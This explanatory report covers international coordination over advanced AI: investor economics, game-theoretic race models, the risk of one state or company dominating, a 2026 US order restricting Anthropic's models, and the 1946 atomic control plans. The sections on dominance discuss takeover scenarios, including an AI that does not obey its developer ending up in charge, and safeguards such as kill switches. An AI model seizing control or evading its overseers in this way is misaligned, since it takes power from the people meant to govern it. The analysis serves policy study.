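# International coordination over advanced AI: nuclear precedents, the risk of one dominant actor, and rewards for investors

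## Who builds general AI, what it costs and what coordination must achieve

International coordination over advanced AI is the attempt by governments, or by the companies that build AI, to agree on who may develop the most capable systems, how fast and under whose inspection. Governments have tried something similar with nuclear technology since 1946, with mixed results, and people who propose rules for AI often borrow from that history. AI differs from nuclear technology in that private investors pay for most of its development and expect a profit.

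Artificial general intelligence (AGI), or general AI, is AI that matches people across nearly all intellectual work. Writers disagree about how capable a system must be to qualify. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires the breadth and skill of a well-educated adult. It divides intelligence into ten abilities, such as reasoning, working memory and visual processing, weights each at 10%, and scores AI models with tests adapted from human psychology. OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%, and its GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%, with zero for storing new long-term memories. OpenAI has since released its GPT-6 models, so these scores are better evidence of the trend than of current ability. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) reserves "full AGI" for a system that does roughly all human intellectual tasks at or beyond expert level, without help.

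*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects most such definitions because human cognition is not itself general, and adds that a definition hardly counts as one if nobody can measure it. Measurability matters for coordination because a treaty that restricts AGI needs a test inspectors can use to tell whether a system qualifies as AGI.

Superintelligence (ASI) is AI that far exceeds people in nearly all fields. The US government now uses almost the same term for AI in general. On September 29, 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". The order, which appears in full in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, gives the new term the legal definition of the old one. An American official who speaks of "super intelligence" may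 therefore mean any AI, including simple systems such as spam filters.

### The developers and their money

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable models of their time. Most are American: OpenAI and Anthropic, both in San Francisco, along with Google, Meta and SpaceX, whose AI division makes the Grok models. Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, is based in London. The main challengers are Chinese and include DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI.

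All of them depend on compute, the computing power needed to train or run a model, measured in chips or in total arithmetic operations (FLOP). A few companies dominate the supply of advanced chips. Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom design them in California, TSMC manufactures most of them in Taiwan, and the Dutch company ASML builds the machines that print the finest circuits. China has its own chip designers and manufacturers, including Huawei and SMIC, but they trail the leaders. An AI agreement between the United States and China would therefore depend on companies in the Netherlands and Taiwan, places that neither government controls, although Beijing claims Taiwan.

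Ownership and supply deals also link the American companies. When Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC bought another $26 billion worth privately, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Amazon and Google each held a stake worth more than $100 billion at the offer price. Google is therefore one of Anthropic's largest owners as well as its competitor. It is also a supplier, and Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026) puts Anthropic's spending commitment to Google at about $114.5 billion.

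Most of the capital goes into data centers. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent over $210 billion on capital investment in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, and planned to spend between $720 billion and $740 billion over the full year. Not all of this spending is for AI, but AI accounts for the surge. A Reuters analysis in Financial Express' *Nasdaq faces $2 trillion wipeout* (2026) found that those four companies and Oracle invested $556.9 billion in the first nine months of the year, more than the $542.9 billion in cash their operations generated. This was the first such shortfall since 2011. The share of operating cash that the five companies returned to shareholders through dividends and buybacks fell from 27.4% to 9.3%.

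Revenue at the frontier developers has grown quickly from a small base. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026) reports that Anthropic took in $41 million in 2023 and $4.59 billion in 2025. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, it took in $16.96 billion, on which The Tech Portal reports an operating loss of $567 million. OpenAI's revenue for the same quarter was $10 billion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), which notes that the two companies have historically calculated revenue differently. OpenAI's adjusted operating loss was $10.9 billion, more than its revenue, according to CNBC figures cited in Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*.

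Both companies have promised to spend far more than they earn. Anthropic has committed to about $895.4 billion in purchases and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. OpenAI has signed up for around $750 billion of computing by the end of the decade, according to a Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026).

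Investors have kept paying because they imagine an enormous market. According to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*, the prospectus in effect puts the opportunity at $40 trillion, the estimated economic value of all the work done by the world's "knowledge workers" in 2025. One percent of that would be $400 billion a year, about six times Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter pace. The estimate is generous because it counts the value of the work rather than what customers would pay a machine to do it, and prices tend to fall when several companies can offer the same product. Still, investors found it persuasive enough for Anthropic to raise $81.3 billion, breaking the record of $75 billion that SpaceX had set in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

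PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026) cites a Bank of America survey in which 52% of fund managers expected at least one of the big data-center builders to announce a spending cut within six months, and only 16% wanted companies to invest more.

### Three aims that pull against each other

Coordination has to serve three aims at once. It should prevent one-actor dominance, in which a state, company or small group gains a lead in AI that lets it impose its will on everyone else. It should limit development that is dangerous no matter who does it. And it should leave a reward for those who fund AI development, who will otherwise stop funding it or fight the agreement.

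Making AI safer can conflict with dispersing power. Fewer developers are easier to monitor and have less reason to hurry, but each holds more power. According to Daily Sabah, Anthropic has argued that making AI less dangerous requires a smaller group to hold the money and make the decisions. Even if this would reduce the risks, everyone else would have to trust the few in control.

Restraint also costs money. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to pace the training and release of AI systems for "as long as is necessary" to be confident of their safety, and to resist business pressure (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). Yet $69.8 billion of the company's commitments fall due within twelve months, and many of its agreements require payment whether or not it uses the capacity, so a pause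 would delay income while leaving much of the bill due. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that Anthropic will not slow frontier development on its own and wants the whole industry to slow down together. OpenAI's flat sales in October and November suggest why a company would not slow down alone, since the Wall Street Journal's sources attributed them largely to the weak debut of a single model, GPT-6.2.

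Investors' rewards can depend on a developer coming close to dominance. Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's core business plan as being to "close the loop", meaning to have AI systems improve AI systems, and says the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. A developer that closed the loop well before anyone else would please its shareholders, but it might also hold the kind of lead that coordination is meant to prevent.

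### Why each side races, and what could change its choice

Countries might race to develop AI even if everyone agreed that a race was bad. Suppose two countries, A and B, can each restrain their AI development or race. The numbers below are invented and show how good each outcome is for A (first number) and B (second number).

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 6, 6 | 1, 8 |
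| **A races** | 8, 1 | 3, 3 |

If B restrains, A gets 6 by restraining and 8 by racing. If B races, A gets 1 by restraining and 3 by racing. Racing is better for A in both cases, and the same is true for B, so both race and get 3 each, when they could have had 6 each by restraining. This is a prisoner's dilemma, the standard example of a collective-action problem, in which individually sensible choices produce a result that nobody wanted. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) uses the same ranking of outcomes for two governments that must each pause or advance, and a mutual race is the only result in its model without an agreement.

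Companies face a version of this problem among themselves. In the model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), a laboratory that speeds up bears only its share of the added danger (a fifth if there are five laboratories) but gets the full benefit of arriving sooner and better odds of winning.

A promise to restrain does not help in the table, because each side gains by breaking it. Verification can help, because it lets each party check that the others are complying, for example through inspections or devices that report how chips are running. Suppose A and B agree to restrain, and each has a probability *p* of catching the other cheating early enough to start racing too. A side that cheats gets 3 if caught and 8 if not, an average of 8 − 5*p*. If both keep the agreement, each gets 6. Cheating is therefore worse than restraint when *p* is above 0.4, so an inspectorate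 that missed half of all violations would still deter it.

Timing matters as much as the rate of detection. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, a breakout that the rival discovers too late is irreversible. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) similarly argues that checks in near-real time make it hard for a cheat to build a large lead. Cost also limits verification. Neither country would pay more for it than the 3 points it gains from the agreement in the table (6 − 3).

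Even with verification, both sides can still end up racing, because A does better by racing from the start if it is sure that B will cheat. The game has become a trust dilemma, or stag hunt, in which mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable and each side's choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

Some writers think the AI race has always been a trust dilemma. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) and *Against racing to AGI* (2025) both argue that a race to the most powerful systems endangers the winner too, through war or loss of control over the AI. In the table, that danger would cut the prize for racing alone from 8 to perhaps 5. Each state would then do better to hold back if the other did, even without inspectors, and *The Manhattan Trap* argues that verification could be far from perfect and still work. In contrast, *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that states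 care about their capability relative to their rival's, and see strategic defeat as immediate and loss of control as distant, so whoever pauses alone loses.

The disagreement is mostly about one number, the value of winning. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) calculates how high the costs must be before a pause serves a state's own interest. Governments' beliefs about the danger will affect their choice more than the danger itself. A government that thinks the risk is small will assume the value of winning is the 8 in the table, whatever the true figure is, and the investment of 2026 seems to reflect the same assumption.

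Verification alone won't persuade a country to sign if it would rather race. Suppose country A is so far ahead that a mutual race would give it 7 points and country B only 1. Mutual restraint, worth 6 points to each, would then leave A worse off than racing. But B would gain 5 points from restraint and could share some of that gain. If B gave A 2 points' worth of money, market access or political concessions, A would end with 8 and B with 4, both better than racing. A would then have a reason to sign, but it could still take the 2 points and cheat, for a total of 10 if B never noticed. To deter cheating, B would now have to catch it more than two-thirds of the time, whereas 40% was enough before.

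In proposals for AI, benefits more often go from the leaders to everyone else. Benefit sharing means giving those who did not develop AI some of its income, access to it or the technology itself, often in return for restraint. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) lists benefit sharing among the incentives that could persuade states that are not at the frontier to join, and cites a suggestion that it may also appeal to leading states that want a larger share of the world market.

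The table treats each country as a single player, which makes the United States in particular look more unified than it is. A concession to Washington does not automatically reach the shareholders who would bear much of the cost of a pause. Ownership usually combines income rights, which are a claim on profits, with control rights, which are a say in decisions, but different people can hold them. Anthropic's public shareholders can profit from the company, but its seven founders hold one special share with 50.1% of the vote. In principle, a government or an international body could likewise take control of how fast a company develops AI and leave the profits with its investors.

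Any attempt at coordination, whether over uranium or AI, raises four questions. Who controls the technology? Who pays whom? Who checks that the parties comply? And what happened when the approach was tried or, if it hasn't been, what objections remain?

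## Whether one developer or state could come to dominate

The fear that one developer or state could come to dominate rests on three steps: AI speeds up AI research, faster research turns a small lead into a large one, and the large lead gives the leader economic, military or political control over everyone else. Only the first step has begun, and the argument fails if any step fails.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, describe the first step as a cycle in which AI systems help engineers build better AI systems, which then give more help with the next ones. The same may happen with chip design and manufacture. If the cycle runs fast enough, the result is an "intelligence explosion". They write that its early stages have arguably begun, because coding agents (AI systems that write and test software) now play a crucial part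 in AI engineering. They also cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts. More than half thought it at least as likely as not that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks, though nobody has been able to test this forecast.

A developer's lead could widen if its AI speeds up its research. For example, if the best models gain 15 points a year on some index of ability, a developer four months ahead leads by 5 points. If its AI then becomes good enough at research to make the developer advance five times as fast, it gains 25 points over the next four months while its rival gains 5, and the gap grows from 5 points to 25.

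At that moment the rival reaches the same threshold and speeds up too. The gap stays at 25 points, which at the new pace is still four months' work, so the leader has gained no time. But it is far more capable during those four months, and whether it comes to dominate depends on whether it can use them to stop the rival from following.

*Thoughts on AGI and world government* (MacAskill and Hadshar, 2026) describes how one developer could come to dominate. Whoever builds AGI first must decide whose instructions it follows, and the obvious choice is the project's own governing board. If AGI then led quickly to superintelligence, the board would have a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough for complete world domination. Its systems might automate more than 99% of the economy, quickly raise an army, disarm other military powers without bloodshed, and use sabotage, persuasion or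 force to stop anyone else from building superintelligence. The project would then be a world government in practice, whatever its founders intended. MacAskill and Hadshar call this speculative. They also assume that the AI does what its developer wants, and if it doesn't, the AI itself could end up in charge.

A country might come to dominate by outgrowing the others, without having to disarm them. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) mentions the possibility of an economy that doubles every year. Suppose a country with a quarter of the world's output began to grow at that rate while the rest of the world grew by 3% a year. It would produce more than half of the world's output within two years and about 90% after five. Other countries would keep their governments and armies, but it could outspend all of them combined.

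### What could hold a leader back

The fivefold acceleration in the example is harder than it may seem, because the slowest parts of research limit its overall speed. If writing code takes half of research time and AI makes it ten times faster, research as a whole becomes only 1.8 times faster. For a fivefold gain, AI would have to remove 80% of the time that research takes, including the time researchers spend waiting for experiments to run. More chips would shorten the wait, but someone has to make them and build their power supply.

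Turning ability into power takes longer still. Sceptics cited by Rendall and colleagues point out that even brilliant ideas must go through procurement and production. A leader that designed a perfect missile defence in a week would still have to build it, and its rivals would probably notice. Some analysts fear that advanced AI could find a nuclear power's submarines and mobile missile launchers and so remove its ability to strike back. The political scientist James Fearon thinks that countermeasures could defeat such attempts, and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. He seems more likely to be right, because an attacker would have to find nearly every warhead to prevent retaliation. The United States could not dictate to the Soviet Union even in the 1940s, when it alone had atomic weapons.

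Rivals can also imitate the leader, and some writers expect espionage to make any advantage short-lived. A rival that stole the leader's model weights, the numbers that hold what a model has learned, would immediately close the 25-point gap. But if it had fewer chips, it could run fewer copies of the model and might soon fall behind again.

Leads among today's developers have been short. In 2026, Anthropic's Mythos alarmed security experts because it could exploit software flaws so quickly, and the company at first restricted it to selected partners. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that by late June the White House was asking OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 as well because of its advanced capabilities. Commercial leads have not lasted either, since Anthropic now reports more revenue than OpenAI.

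A close race today is weaker evidence against the feedback argument than it seems, because the argument's supporters would expect close competition until one developer's AI takes over most of its research. Public releases may also hide the real gap, since a developer that had automated its research could keep its best model for its own use and sell an older one.

A rival that could not catch up might still make threats. MacAskill and Hadshar suggest that other countries could demand the leader's model weights by threatening war or by withholding essential parts for making chips. The Netherlands, home of ASML, could withhold parts without using force. Sabotaging data centres would be more aggressive than that but would fall short of war. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over what looks like harmless activity,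 particularly while politicians still regard superintelligence as science fiction. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war over Cuba in 1962, and they think a government might do so again if it could see that a rival's AI was undergoing an intelligence explosion. A threatened state would gain most by acting before the leader's advantage is decisive, but at that stage it would have the least evidence that it needs to act.

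These checks make sudden world domination unlikely as long as rivals can see what the leader is doing and the chip supply depends on several countries. They offer less protection against a country that outgrows the others over several years, because the others would have no obvious reason to fight at any single moment.

### What the hope of dominance does to safety

States and companies may race for dominance even if it is unattainable. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) built an early model of such a race that later writers have drawn on. They assumed that the first AI would be extremely powerful and studied how much safety competitors would sacrifice to build it. They did not test whether the winner would dominate.

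In the model, *n* teams compete. Each has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score always wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. When *e* is 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

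If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, a team that lowers its safety level *s* by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth *se*, so the expected gain is ε*se*/μ. But the team's AI also becomes more dangerous in the cases where it would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/*n*. The gain equals the loss when *s* = μ/(*en*). If that figure is above 1, teams choose complete safety. Teams therefore take fewer precautions when there are more of them (a higher *n*), when they dislike each other more (a higher *e*), and when skill matters less relative to taking risks (a lower μ).

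The probability of disaster also depends on what the teams know. The figures below are calculated from the model's formulas, with enmity at its maximum (*e* = 1) and μ = 2, meaning that differences in skill can be up to twice as large as the advantage from dropping every precaution.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| No team's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% |
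| Every team's | 42% | 67% |

With five ignorant teams, halving the enmity reduces the risk from 60% to 20%. More teams usually make the race more dangerous, but they can make it safer when each team knows only its own capability. Weak teams then take the biggest risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many competitors than against one. With μ = 4 and *e* = 0.5, the risk falls from 4.7% with two teams to 4.0% with five.

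Armstrong and colleagues conclude that merging teams would usually help, though it would also concentrate power. Their result on information also complicates verification, because inspectors who report that a rival is just behind may give the leader a reason to cut corners.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, drop the assumption that the smallest lead guarantees victory and instead let a lead improve a state's odds of winning. Races in their model are usually more dangerous when a small lead improves those odds a lot. Information can reduce the danger by showing states that they are far apart, which makes them compete less, or increase it by showing them that they are close, which gives them more reason to skimp on safety. The case against openness is therefore strongest when a tiny lead would settle the race, which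 is unlikely in a real AI race, with its false starts and lucky discoveries.

In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of risky technology races, a lagging state that is not very capable, or is only moderately hostile to the leader, does not use a risky technology unless it catches up. The danger is greater when the lagging state is both able to compete and bitterly hostile.

Fear of a shared disaster could stop the race only if holding back would make the disaster less likely. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a race in which the winner takes everything and a misaligned AGI, one whose goals differ from its makers', harms winner and loser alike. Because each side suffers the disaster whoever causes it, the harm cancels out when a side compares moving now with waiting, and each side chooses based on its fear of coming second.

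*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* is more hopeful because it assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe and pausing carries none. The model's formulas can be applied to two equally capable states that are fairly sure superintelligence is possible. If the loser of the race gets nothing and the rival also pauses, pausing becomes worthwhile for a state once a loss of control would be about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win would be good. If the rival is racing, a loss of control must be 8.9 times as bad. If the loser keeps 30% of the value of winning, these thresholds fall to 0.8 and 5.9. A credible promise that the loser will still do reasonably well, such as an agreement to share benefits, therefore makes it easier to agree on a pause.

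### A government's power over a company's models

A government can control who uses the best AI without building any. On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two most capable models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). To be sure of complying, the company switched off both models for every customer, including Americans. Fable, which had the same abilities as Mythos but extra guardrails to make it safe for the public, had been on general release for a few days.

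The order was an unusual use of export controls. Ghaffary and Eastland reported for Bloomberg, in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*, that the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a private letter requiring it to get permission before giving any foreign national access. They called the order the US government's most significant intervention so far in an AI company's operations, and noted that it raised legal questions about whether export controls can regulate access to a model. Gold (2026), in *Anthropic suspends all access to Mythos model*, reported that officials had earlier discussed an executive order banning foreign nationals from working on such models, but never drafted one.

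The government feared that hostile users could "jailbreak" Fable (get around its guardrails). According to Gold, the warning came from Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest shareholders. Anthropic replied that the technique was essentially to ask the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do what the demonstration showed. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying this, but the government's letter gave no details that would have settled whether it was right.

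On June 26 the government eased the restrictions on Mythos, and more than 100 American companies and federal agencies regained access, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). On June 30 it lifted the controls on both models. Anthropic said it would let federal authorities test its frontier models before release and would assign research teams to work on the government's concerns. Meanwhile, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to partners the administration had approved, but said this kind of process should not become the long-term default.

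The suspension lasted less than three weeks and gave the United States no lasting power over any other country, but it showed how much foreign users depend on decisions in Washington. The order covered even British officials at the AI Security Institute, which had helped test Fable's safeguards. Users everywhere could still use Anthropic's older models or its competitors' products. If one American developer had been far ahead of the rest, users would have had no equivalent, and the same order would have given Washington real leverage over other governments.

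### A state, a company or a few people

The June order supports MacAskill and Hadshar's view that a private company is less likely to become a world government than a project run by one or more states. A company's own government starts with far more force than the company, can monitor it, and can take it over if it becomes too powerful. But a takeover would not end the danger of dominance, because the government would then hold the power itself and only other countries could restrain it from outside.

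Elections, courts and parliaments restrain democratic governments from within, but they work slowly. A reader replying to MacAskill and Hadshar objects that nobody has tested democratic institutions when officials could seize so much power so quickly. MacAskill and Hadshar acknowledge that government control might increase the risk of concentrated power, because governments face fewer checks than companies do.

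A few people could also seize power inside a company or a government. Dictators have always needed soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom might refuse an order. AI systems that did the same jobs might obey whoever controlled their instructions. In a company, that person could be the chief executive, who might outwit the board, collude with it and the largest shareholders, or ignore them once AGI existed. Outside shareholders may be a weak defence. At Anthropic, the seven founders can already outvote all of them through a special share. In a government, the person in control could be a president or the head of a security service. People abroad might struggle to tell whether the country or only a handful of its citizens held the lead.

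MacAskill and Hadshar would reduce this risk by having several democracies run the first AGI project together. Suppose, they suggest, that any given democratic leader has a 20% chance of trying to turn the project into an autocracy. If four leaders had to agree, the chance would be 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. They call this a very simplified model, and it works only if the leaders' decisions are independent. But allies tend to face the same crises. If there were a 5% chance of a crisis that made each leader 80% likely to agree, the overall risk would be about 2%, even if each leader's average chance remained 20%.

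The calculation also requires every leader to have a veto. But in Forethought's own proposal, the United States would hold 52% of the votes, enough to settle most questions alone. Only major decisions, such as what values to train into the AI, would need a two-thirds majority and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members.

A joint monopoly would also weaken the forces that might hold back a single leader. Forethought wants a monopoly, at least for a short time, because a project without competitors would be free to slow down during an intelligence explosion. But competitors might also restrain the leader by copying its work, offering an alternative to its products and threatening it if it goes too far. MacAskill and Hadshar accept that outsiders would find it harder to restrain a group of countries than a single one. The group would have more military power and fewer adversaries,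 and it could include the whole chip supply chain.

To stop the United States from seizing the finished AI, Forethought would give every founding member access to kill switches in the data centres and, if technically feasible, divide the encrypted model weights among them. These safeguards would protect the members from each other. Countries outside the project would rely on the members' promise not to use AI to violate their sovereignty, which they would be least able to enforce once the project had succeeded.

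## The 1946 plans to put atomic energy under international control

In 1944, a year before the first atomic bomb exploded, the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Britain and the United States to tell the Soviet Union that they were building one. He expected an arms race after the war and thought only international control could prevent it. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), a study of the negotiations that followed, reports that Bohr wanted a complete exchange of scientific information and some guarantee of common security. He did not explain how countries would inspect each other or what would happen to existing weapons and factories.

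Bohr met Winston Churchill in May and Franklin Roosevelt in August. Churchill thought Bohr was close to committing a crime by discussing the subject with Soviet citizens. Roosevelt seemed receptive, but he and Churchill later worried that Bohr might leak secrets.

Vannevar Bush and James Conant, two of the American government's senior scientific advisers, appealed more directly to national interest. In September 1944 they predicted that the American and British lead would last three or four years at most, according to *The Manhattan Project*, a history of the bomb's development. If they were right, sharing control would mean giving up an advantage that the two countries would soon lose anyway.

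The idea became official policy after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945. In December the American, British and Soviet foreign ministers agreed to set up a United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, and the UN General Assembly created it in January 1946. The State Department appointed a committee under Dean Acheson, its second-ranking official, to prepare an American proposal. The committee passed the work to five consultants, chaired by David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power company. The others were three business executives and J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had led the laboratory that designed the bomb.

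### Why the consultants did not trust inspection

The Acheson-Lilienthal Report, formally *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), was written by consultants who first tried to make inspection work. Under the system they considered, every country would promise not to build atomic bombs, and international inspectors would check its mines, reactors and factories. After seven weeks of study, the consultants unanimously concluded that such a system offered no prospect of security.

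The main difficulty for the 1946 plans was that peaceful and military work looked alike. A bomb needs either plutonium, which a reactor makes from uranium, or uranium-235, which a plant separates from ordinary uranium. A country that only wants electricity can use much of the same equipment. Inspectors would therefore have to work out what a government intended to do with its material, and those intentions could change after the inspectors left.

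Inspection on this scale would also be unpleasant for everyone involved. The consultants cited an estimate that a single separation plant would need 300 inspectors, who would have to check people as well as instruments and accounts. They would need to know where scientists, and probably students, worked. Talented scientists would not want to spend their careers policing others, but without them the inspectorate would fall behind the technology and might not recognise a new kind of factory. Any country that suspected its neighbours of cheating would have a reason to start a secret project.

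### An international owner

Barnard and colleagues proposed to take the dangerous work away from national governments. A UN agency called the Atomic Development Authority would own or lease every useful deposit of uranium and thorium (a metal that reactors can turn into bomb material) and would run the mines and refineries. It would own all the plants that made plutonium or separated uranium-235, including the American ones at Hanford and Oak Ridge. Only the Authority could do research on atomic explosives. Countries and their companies could still run small research reactors, produce radioactive materials for industry and eventually generate power, using fuel leased from the Authority.

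This would make cheating much easier to recognise. If only the Authority could mine uranium, any other uranium mine would be illegal, and inspectors would not have to prove what its owner planned to do with the ore. The Authority's engineers would also learn a lot about each country's atomic work by running plants there and advising its reactor operators. If they suspected a site they had no right to enter, the Authority might ask an international court to request access.

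The consultants said little about money. The Authority would sell by-products such as radium, and its reactors would generate heat and power. But the consultants did not settle what the Authority should charge, how it should compensate the owners of the deposits it took over, or how countries should share the costs and benefits. The consultants could postpone these questions because governments had paid for the bomb and no investors were waiting for a return.

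The consultants also relied on "denaturing", a doubtful technique that meant mixing another isotope, or variety of the same element, into nuclear fuel so that it would still run a reactor but would not work in a bomb. They admitted that a skilled country might reverse the process. The government published their report on March 28, 1946. Less than two weeks later, a Department of State press release, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946), announced that leading bomb scientists had met to examine how much safety denaturing offered. Denaturing never became the safeguard the consultants had hoped for, which weakened their case for letting countries run power reactors under light supervision.

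The Authority would have no army, so a government could seize the plants on its territory. The consultants therefore proposed spreading plants and stockpiles among countries in a "strategic balance". If one government seized its share, the others would know what it was planning and could take over the plants on their own soil.

But the balance would also bring more countries closer to a bomb. Bernard Baruch, who later presented the American plan at the UN, estimated that a country starting from nothing might need several years to build one, but only twelve months if it seized a working plant, or less if it had also prepared in secret. The consultants were in effect accepting a shorter warning in return for a clearer one. This made sense if the alternative was secret national projects, but it would have been hard to persuade Americans who expected to keep their monopoly for decades to accept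 it.

### Baruch's changes and the Soviet reply

President Truman gave Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, the power to shape the American proposal, largely because Congress found him acceptable. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for the consultants. *The Baruch Plan* (1946), his speech to the Commission on June 14, kept the Authority but changed the terms attached to it.

The most famous change was Baruch's proposal to stop the veto from protecting anyone who broke the atomic agreement. Under the UN Charter, any of the five permanent members of the Security Council (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) could veto the punishment of a country. Baruch also demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for offences such as possessing a bomb or seizing one of the Authority's plants. He did not specify the punishment, but Zaidi and Dafoe say it could have included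 atomic attack.

Two other changes are less clear in Baruch's own words. Zaidi and Dafoe write that he left mining and refining to private industry. In the speech, he asked for as little interference as possible with existing businesses, but he also wanted uranium and thorium under the Authority's "dominion" and left the exact form of control open. They also write that he insisted on a survey of Soviet resources as a first step. Baruch proposed a survey of the whole world's supplies, and the consultants had already made control of raw materials the Authority's first job. Still, the survey would have put the Soviet Union at a greater disadvantage, because it had less than the United States to bargain with besides its secrets.

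The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied five days later with a plan to ban atomic weapons and destroy the existing ones, all of which were American. The table compares his plan, as Zaidi and Dafoe summarise it, with the two American plans.

| | Acheson-Lilienthal Report | Baruch Plan | Gromyko Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Stages** | Raw materials first, then production plants, then explosives | Raw materials early on; the charter sets later stages | Disarmament first |
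| **Ownership** | Authority owns mines and dangerous plants | Authority owns or manages dangerous plants; private mining possible | Countries keep their mines and plants |
| **Enforcement** | Early warning, so that others can respond | Punishment without a veto | National laws punish violators; the veto remains |
| **Timing of US disarmament** | Left to negotiation | Once controls and penalties are working | Within three months of the treaty taking effect |

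Baruch made the veto his central issue, although several American critics thought it hardly mattered. Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce, pointed out that if a country broke the treaty, the others could respond however they liked, even by going to war, regardless of any vote at the United Nations. By telling the public that the veto issue was essential, Baruch also made it harder to compromise.

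### The order of steps

Wallace's more serious objection was to the order in which each side would give things up. In a letter to Truman in July 1946, he wrote that Moscow had only "two cards which she can use in negotiating with us": the Americans did not know how far Soviet research had got or how much uranium and thorium the Soviet Union had. The United States held bombs, factories making more, long-range bombers and bases around the world. Yet it was asking Moscow to disclose both pieces of information before Washington decided whether to continue negotiating. Someone leaked the letter in September, and Truman asked for Wallace's resignation two days later.

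Zaidi and Dafoe call this arrangement a "hidden U.S. veto", because the United States could abandon the process after the survey and lose very little. The consultants had similarly reassured American readers that if the plan broke down at any point in the transition, the United States would be "in a favorable position with regard to atomic weapons". That advantage gave the Soviet Union a reason to refuse the plan.

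Some Soviet concessions would also have been permanent. Once the Soviet Union had revealed where its uranium was, it could not take that information back, whereas the United States could rebuild its bombs if it kept its factories. *Pravda*, the Communist Party newspaper, asked why the United States should be able to go on making bombs through most of the process.

Gromyko's plan had the opposite fault. The United States would destroy its bombs within three months and then have to trust that the Soviet Union was not secretly building its own. Washington found this unacceptable, and historians believe Moscow expected it to.

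American officials also worried about giving away knowledge. Acheson's committee estimated that the information needed just to discuss the plan might shorten a well-equipped rival's five-year bomb project by up to a year. Smaller, more equal steps might have helped, but the two sides had such different things to trade that they would have struggled to agree on what counted as equal.

### The transparency-security trade-off

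Even a fair order of steps would have left a deeper problem, because inspection could have revealed bombing targets to the United States. To satisfy Washington that no secret bomb project existed, inspectors would have had to travel widely in the Soviet Union and learn where its mines, laboratories and factories were.

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is rare mainly because of this trade-off, and Zaidi and Dafoe apply their explanation to 1946. An agreement needs enough transparency to show each side that the other is not secretly arming, but that much transparency may expose the inspected side to attack. The two sides can agree only if some level of inspection would reassure one without leaving the other too vulnerable.

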